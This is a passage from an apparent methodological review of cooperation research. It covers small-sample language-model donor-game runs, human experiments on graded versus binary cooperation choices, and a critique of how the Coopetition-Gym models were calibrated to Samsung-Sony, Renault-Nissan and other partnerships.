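Two of the five Claude runs in the donor game failed to develop cooperation. Three successes in five are consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, so Vallinder and Hughes had little basis for calling Claude's cooperation reliable. They also suggest that a society needs some minimum generosity at the start. Average gifts in the first generation were 44% and 47% in the failed runs and 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful ones. Even if early gifts had no effect, the two failed runs would have the two lowest averages by chance one time in ten.

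Such small samples are common. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), in which agents can contribute any proportion of their wealth, has three runs for each of 36 conditions. Nishimoto and colleagues ran ten trials for each communication delay. Having many agents in each run doesn't make up for having few runs, because the agents respond to one another and one early gift can affect the whole society.

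GPT-4o failed to develop cooperation in all five of its donor game runs, which is enough to show that language models do not always develop it under these rules. Estimating how often a model cooperates requires more runs and more than one prompt. In Bin Tareaf's binary game, Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of all 30 standard runs, but asking it to reason step by step before answering reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

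## Experiments with people and comparison with real partnerships

Roberts and Sherratt proposed that partners who can choose how much to cooperate could start small and build up cooperation in steps. Early simulations with several moves suggested that extra choices make cooperation harder. Experiments with people offer some support for both ideas, but the results depend heavily on the game.

### Do people start small?

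*The development of cooperative relationships* (Roberts and Renwick, 2003) reports an experiment in which people increased their donations over successive rounds, as the "raise the stakes" strategy predicts. But the strategy also makes each increase depend on whether the partner matched the last one. People who grew more generous as they got used to the game would produce the same rise in average donations. A programmed partner that never matches an increase could separate the two explanations, because people who were raising the stakes would stop increasing their donations, while people who were only getting used to the game would continue.

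*Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson, 2008) tested whether building up gradually creates trust by controlling how investments could change over time. In the game, one player invests in another, who can return some of the proceeds. One group of investors could make only small, increasing investments. Other groups had to send less each time, could send any amount each time, or made a single investment. The results were mixed, so the experiment does not establish a general advantage for starting small.

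People may also increase their cooperation early in a game and reduce it later. In *It takes two* (2024), adolescents played a repeated trust game, and their investments rose until about the midpoint, then fell as they began to expect defection near the end. An agent that only raises its cooperation level when its partner matches it would not reproduce this decline. It would also have to account for the number of rounds left.

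Small gifts also cost the giver little, which complicates the comparison. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* compared how the same people behaved in Prisoner's Dilemmas with different stakes. The table groups them by their choice in a separate one-shot game for 1,000 yen and omits those who cooperated partially.

| Behaviour in the 1,000-yen game | People | Cooperation at low stakes | At medium stakes | At high stakes |
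|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated fully | 40 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Did not cooperate at all | 151 | 71.5% | 49.0% | 24.5% |

A small first step limits the loss to a bad partner, but these figures suggest that it also reveals little about whether the partner is bad. If we treat the percentages as chances of cooperating, a stranger from one of these two groups has a 21% chance of being a full cooperator before any move. That chance rises to only 25% if the stranger cooperates at low stakes, compared with 47% if the stranger cooperates at high stakes.

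Some animals increase their cooperation by changing the kind of help they give. *Monk parakeets ‘test the waters’ when forming new relationships* (2025) describes unfamiliar female vampire bats that groomed each other before they began sharing food, which is a greater sacrifice. A model in which agents vary the amount of one kind of help would not represent that change.

### Extra choices among strangers

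To isolate the effect of graded choice, an experiment must vary only the number of options. Gangadharan and Nikiforakis (2009), in *Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?*, did this with a public goods game and found that groups of four cooperated more when they had fewer options. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, report that the study compared two options with ten, that the difference appeared only in the early rounds, and that pairs showed no difference.

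*Choice Flexibility and Long-Run Cooperation* (Camera, Kim and Rojo Arjona, 2022) found the opposite among strangers. In the experiment, 384 students took turns as donor and recipient. Each donor had 6 points and could give up points to help the recipient. In the binary version, the donor gave up all 6 points or none, and giving all 6 earned the recipient 15 points. In the other versions, donors could give from 0 to 6 points in half-point steps, which made 13 levels.

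Each game lasted at least 16 rounds, and from then on each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. People played some games with a fixed partner and others in groups of 12, where they played with a random member each round. In the groups, people couldn't identify their partners or see their past choices, but everyone saw the group's average contribution.

The three graded versions differed in how much partial help was worth. In one, the benefit was proportional to the gift. In the other two, it included a 6-point bonus once the gift passed a threshold, which was low in one version and high in the other.

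| Version | Benefit from a gift of 1.5 points | Cooperation among 12 strangers | Cooperation in fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | Not available | 44% | 81% |
| 13 choices, proportional benefit | 3.75 | 58% | 83% |
| 13 choices, bonus at a low threshold | 8.25 | 62% | 83% |
| 13 choices, bonus at a high threshold | 2.25 | 43% | 70% |

The version with a proportional benefit best isolates the effect of graded choices, because it differs from the binary version only in the number of choices. Cooperation among strangers was 14 percentage points higher than in the binary version, but the evidence for a difference was borderline (P = 0.06). The evidence was stronger for the version with a low threshold (P = 0.004), but that version also made small gifts more valuable. None of the graded versions significantly raised cooperation in fixed pairs.

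The increase came mainly from people who would otherwise have given nothing, and who apparently gave something because they could give a little. In the first round among strangers, the share of donors giving nothing fell by about 20 percentage points in the two successful versions, while the share giving everything did not change significantly. Camera and colleagues also estimated people's strategies and found that fewer people always defected.

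Cooperation always declines in the simulations where agents meet at random and never respond to one another. These strangers could respond to the group average, so their behaviour does not contradict that result. But it shows that the outcome of a simulation of strangers can depend on a small amount of public information.

### Fast replies and a slider

In the best-known experiment on continuous play, Friedman and Oprea's *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), pairs could only cooperate or defect, with no graded choices in between. They played for 60 seconds, could switch moves at any time, and earned points continuously. In most versions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. It was less than half as high when the researchers divided the minute into eight periods, and close to zero when people played only once.

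Defection is less profitable when players can respond quickly. With eight equal periods, a defector can exploit a cooperator for 7.5 seconds before the cooperator can respond. When players can switch at any time, the advantage lasts only until the other player reacts. In further sessions, cooperation rose almost in proportion to how much the periods were shortened, and with one-second periods it approached the level in continuous play.

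Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested graded choice in games where players could reply quickly. Their 142 participants played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six or nine, and each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average. In three sessions, people could only cooperate or defect. In the other three, they moved a slider between 0 and 1 and received the interpolated payoff.

In the base version, two full cooperators earned 14 points each and two defectors earned 10 each. If only one player cooperated, that player earned 6 and the defector earned 18. This is the linear payoff with B = 8 and C = 4, plus 10 points for each player. In theory, the slider should not make cooperation harder to sustain here, because players need the same chance of continued play to sustain any shared level of cooperation.

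Yet the slider reduced cooperation. With two choices, pairs cooperated 57% of the time across all versions of the payoffs, and they cooperated more as the session went on. With the slider, hardly any groups reached full cooperation, and cooperation improved little with experience. The researchers' regression estimates that the slider lowered cooperation by about 25 percentage points for pairs playing the base version halfway through a session. The estimated drop was almost zero for groups of nine, which cooperated only 13% of the time even with two choices.

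People with sliders could respond as quickly as people with two buttons, so slow retaliation cannot explain the loss. Too few players were willing to go first, although the researchers had expected that players might start with low levels of cooperation and raise them together. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison involves only three sessions of each kind, and people in a session kept meeting one another in new groups.

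### How the experiments compare with the simulations

The table sets the main comparisons side by side.

| Experiment | Choices compared | Players | Effect of more choices on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangadharan and Nikiforakis | 2 and 10 | Groups of four | Lower in early rounds |
| Gangadharan and Nikiforakis | 2 and 10 | Pairs | None |
| Camera and colleagues | 2 and 13 | Fixed pairs | No significant increase |
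| Camera and colleagues | 2 and 13 | Groups of 12 strangers | Higher in two of three versions |
| Martínez-Martínez and Normann | 2 and a slider | Groups of two to nine | Much lower overall |

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also describe a one-shot experiment by Heuer and Orland that tested mixed rather than graded strategies. Participants decided how many of ten partners to cooperate with, and they cooperated less than people who made a single choice.

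Darwen and Yao's finding that more choices reduce cooperation in simulations is therefore not a general rule about people. The slider experiment comes closest to matching it. Average cooperation in pairs and groups of three stayed low and roughly constant within each game, as in a simulated population stuck at partial cooperation. But Darwen and Yao's populations got stuck because selection had left few strategies that answered generosity with generosity. Selection cannot explain the low cooperation in Düsseldorf, where people played for about half an hour.

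Chong and Yao's argument about ambiguous moves may fit the experiments with people better, since moving a slider from 0.3 to 0.5 is a less clear signal than switching from defection to cooperation. To test this explanation, researchers could let players announce a target level along with each move. If ambiguity is the problem, the announcements should increase cooperation more among players with sliders than among players who can only cooperate or defect.

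Extra choices helped strangers, but the slider did not help groups of nine, where binary cooperation was also low. Low binary cooperation is therefore not enough to predict that extra choices will help. The two experiments also differed in their payoffs, timing, interface and what players knew about one another. Until researchers run both kinds of group under the same rules, it will be hard to say when a modeller should expect graded choice to help.

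### What the scores for real partnerships measure

Experiments test how individuals behave in a game. Some modellers instead compare their simulations with the history of real organisations. *Coopetition-Gym v1* reports the following scores for its four games based on real partnerships.

| Partnership | Points | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung and Sony's joint venture for LCD panels | 59 of 60 | 98.3% |
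| The Renault-Nissan car alliance | 49 of 60 | 81.7% |
| The Apache web server project | 52 of 60 | 86.7% |
| Apple's App Store and its developers | 48 of 55 | 87.3% |

The percentages are shares of the points available under the project's own scoring rules, so a score of 98.3% does not mean that the model predicted 98.3% of what Samsung and Sony did.

The method for the Samsung-Sony case appears in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), an earlier report on how partners depend on each other. Pant and Yu first turned descriptions of the venture into numbers. For Sony, they gave manufacturing capacity a weight of 0.5 and rated its dependence on Samsung for that capacity at 1. They gave production expertise a weight of 0.4 and a rating of 0.9. Sony's total dependence on Samsung was then

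0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86.

The same method gave 0.64 for Samsung's dependence on Sony. Each company's dependence is the weight it puts on the other's payoff. These weights come from judgments about the case, and different judgments would change them. For example, if Pant and Yu had rated Sony's dependence for manufacturing capacity at 0.8, Sony's total would have been 0.76.

Three more numbers determine how much each company contributes in the model. They set how the companies split the value of their joint product, the strength of that product, and the value of a company's own contribution. The model therefore has at least five adjustable numbers and a choice of formula.

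The scoring rules award points when the model's results fall within certain ranges. One is how much contributions rise when the partnership's benefits are included. Pant and Yu considered a rise of 15–50% realistic, based on industry analyses of how joint ventures increase production. Their first formula, which used a power of the contribution, produced a rise of 166% and scored 46 out of 60. They then tried a logarithmic formula with several settings, the best of which produced a rise of 41% and scored 58.

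The historical range therefore helped to select the formula and then counted as evidence that the formula was right. This search was likely to produce a high score even if the formula describes the companies poorly. Growth in a factory's output is also an uncertain measure of cooperation, since it could come from rising demand for televisions.

In the logarithmic version, the contribution rises from 19 units to 26.87. The starting value would be 19 for any two companies, because that is where 20 ln(1 + a) − a is highest. It is also just below the range of 20 to 60 given in the scoring rules for this value.

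*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* supports the logarithmic formula with more than 22,000 trials and a P value below 0.001. The trials varied the model's settings and compared the two formulas under the same scoring rules, and the logarithmic formula kept its advantage. The trials added no observations of Samsung or Sony, so the P value does not measure how well the model matches the venture.

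### The Renault-Nissan case

A companion report with the same main title, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), covers trust and the Renault-Nissan alliance. There is no numerical record of trust between the two companies over time to fit the model to, so Pant and Yu rated the case history on seven-point scales, converted the ratings into model settings, and checked whether simulated trust followed the documented course of the relationship.

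The Renault-Nissan alliance has gone through five phases. Renault rescued Nissan in 1999, and the companies then cooperated for many years. A crisis began in November 2018, when prosecutors in Tokyo arrested the alliance's leader, Carlos Ghosn. Relations remained strained for years, then began a tentative recovery in 2023.

The trust model has seven adjustable settings, which gives it a lot of freedom to match five phases. Pant and Yu also knew about the crisis and the slow recovery when they chose the settings. The match shows that the model can represent such a history, but it would be stronger evidence if the ratings had come from people who did not know how the partnership turned out.

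The report gives two values for Nissan's early dependence on Renault: 0.78 in a calculation and 0.65 in the caption of a diagram. The discrepancy probably makes little difference to the simulated trust, because the setting that represents dependence had almost no influence on the results in the report's own tests. The speeds at which trust rises and falls mattered far more.

Those tests also illustrate how an assumption can look like a finding. Pant and Yu ran the model with 78,125 combinations of settings and found that trust typically fell three times as fast as it rose. They presented this as a property that emerges from the model and matches research on human behaviour. But they had used these speeds:

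| Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Speed at which trust rises | 0.05, 0.075, 0.10, 0.125, 0.15 |
| Speed at which trust falls | 0.15, 0.225, 0.30, 0.375, 0.45 |

Each value in the second row is three times the one above it, so the median and average ratios between the rows can be calculated without a simulation. When every value in one row is paired with every value in the other, the median ratio must be exactly 3 and the average about 3.48. The report gives an average of 3.47.

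For the other two cases, the modellers used records such as Apache's code changes and mailing lists, and built Apple's actual commission rates into the App Store game. In all four cases, they knew the history before they calibrated the model. *Coopetition-Gym v1* describes the cases as retrospective, "not prospective predictions". It says they show that the formulas can represent real partnerships, a much weaker claim than the percentages might suggest.

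### Reproducing a known pattern and predicting a new one

Reproducing a known pattern means matching it with a model that researchers could adjust, or choose from several versions, after seeing the pattern. This is a useful first check, because a model that cannot represent a slow recovery of trust is a poor guide to alliances that had one. But many models can pass it. For example, the rule "trust falls after a serious dispute and then slowly recovers" would reproduce the outline of the Renault-Nissan history without accounting for dependence, reputation or payoffs.

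Tuning a model to match a result is harder when the model has to predict it, because the modeller must fix the formula and settings before seeing the result. A prediction is also more informative when rival explanations predict different results, as they did in the Papua New Guinea experiment. Even then, a model that matches people on one measure may not match them on another. Language model agents, for example, came close to people's average level of cooperation, but individual agents behaved differently from individual people.

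Pant and Yu could test their model on 20 little-known, completed joint ventures. A researcher outside the project would collect documents from each venture's first two years, remove the companies' names, and keep all later documents sealed. Other people would use the existing scales to rate how much the partners depended on each other. Pant and Yu would then publish a forecast of whether the partners' combined investment in each venture would rise or fall over the next three years. They could not change the formula or settings after that.

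The forecasts would need to beat a simple alternative, such as assuming that the trend of the first two years continues. If that rule is right for 13 of the 20 ventures and the model is right for 14, the model's equations for dependence and trust have added almost nothing. If the model is right for 18, the equations probably capture something that the trend does not. The modellers should also publish forecasts made with all the dependence ratings set to the same value. If those do equally well, the detailed ratings are not improving the forecasts, even if the model predicts successfully.
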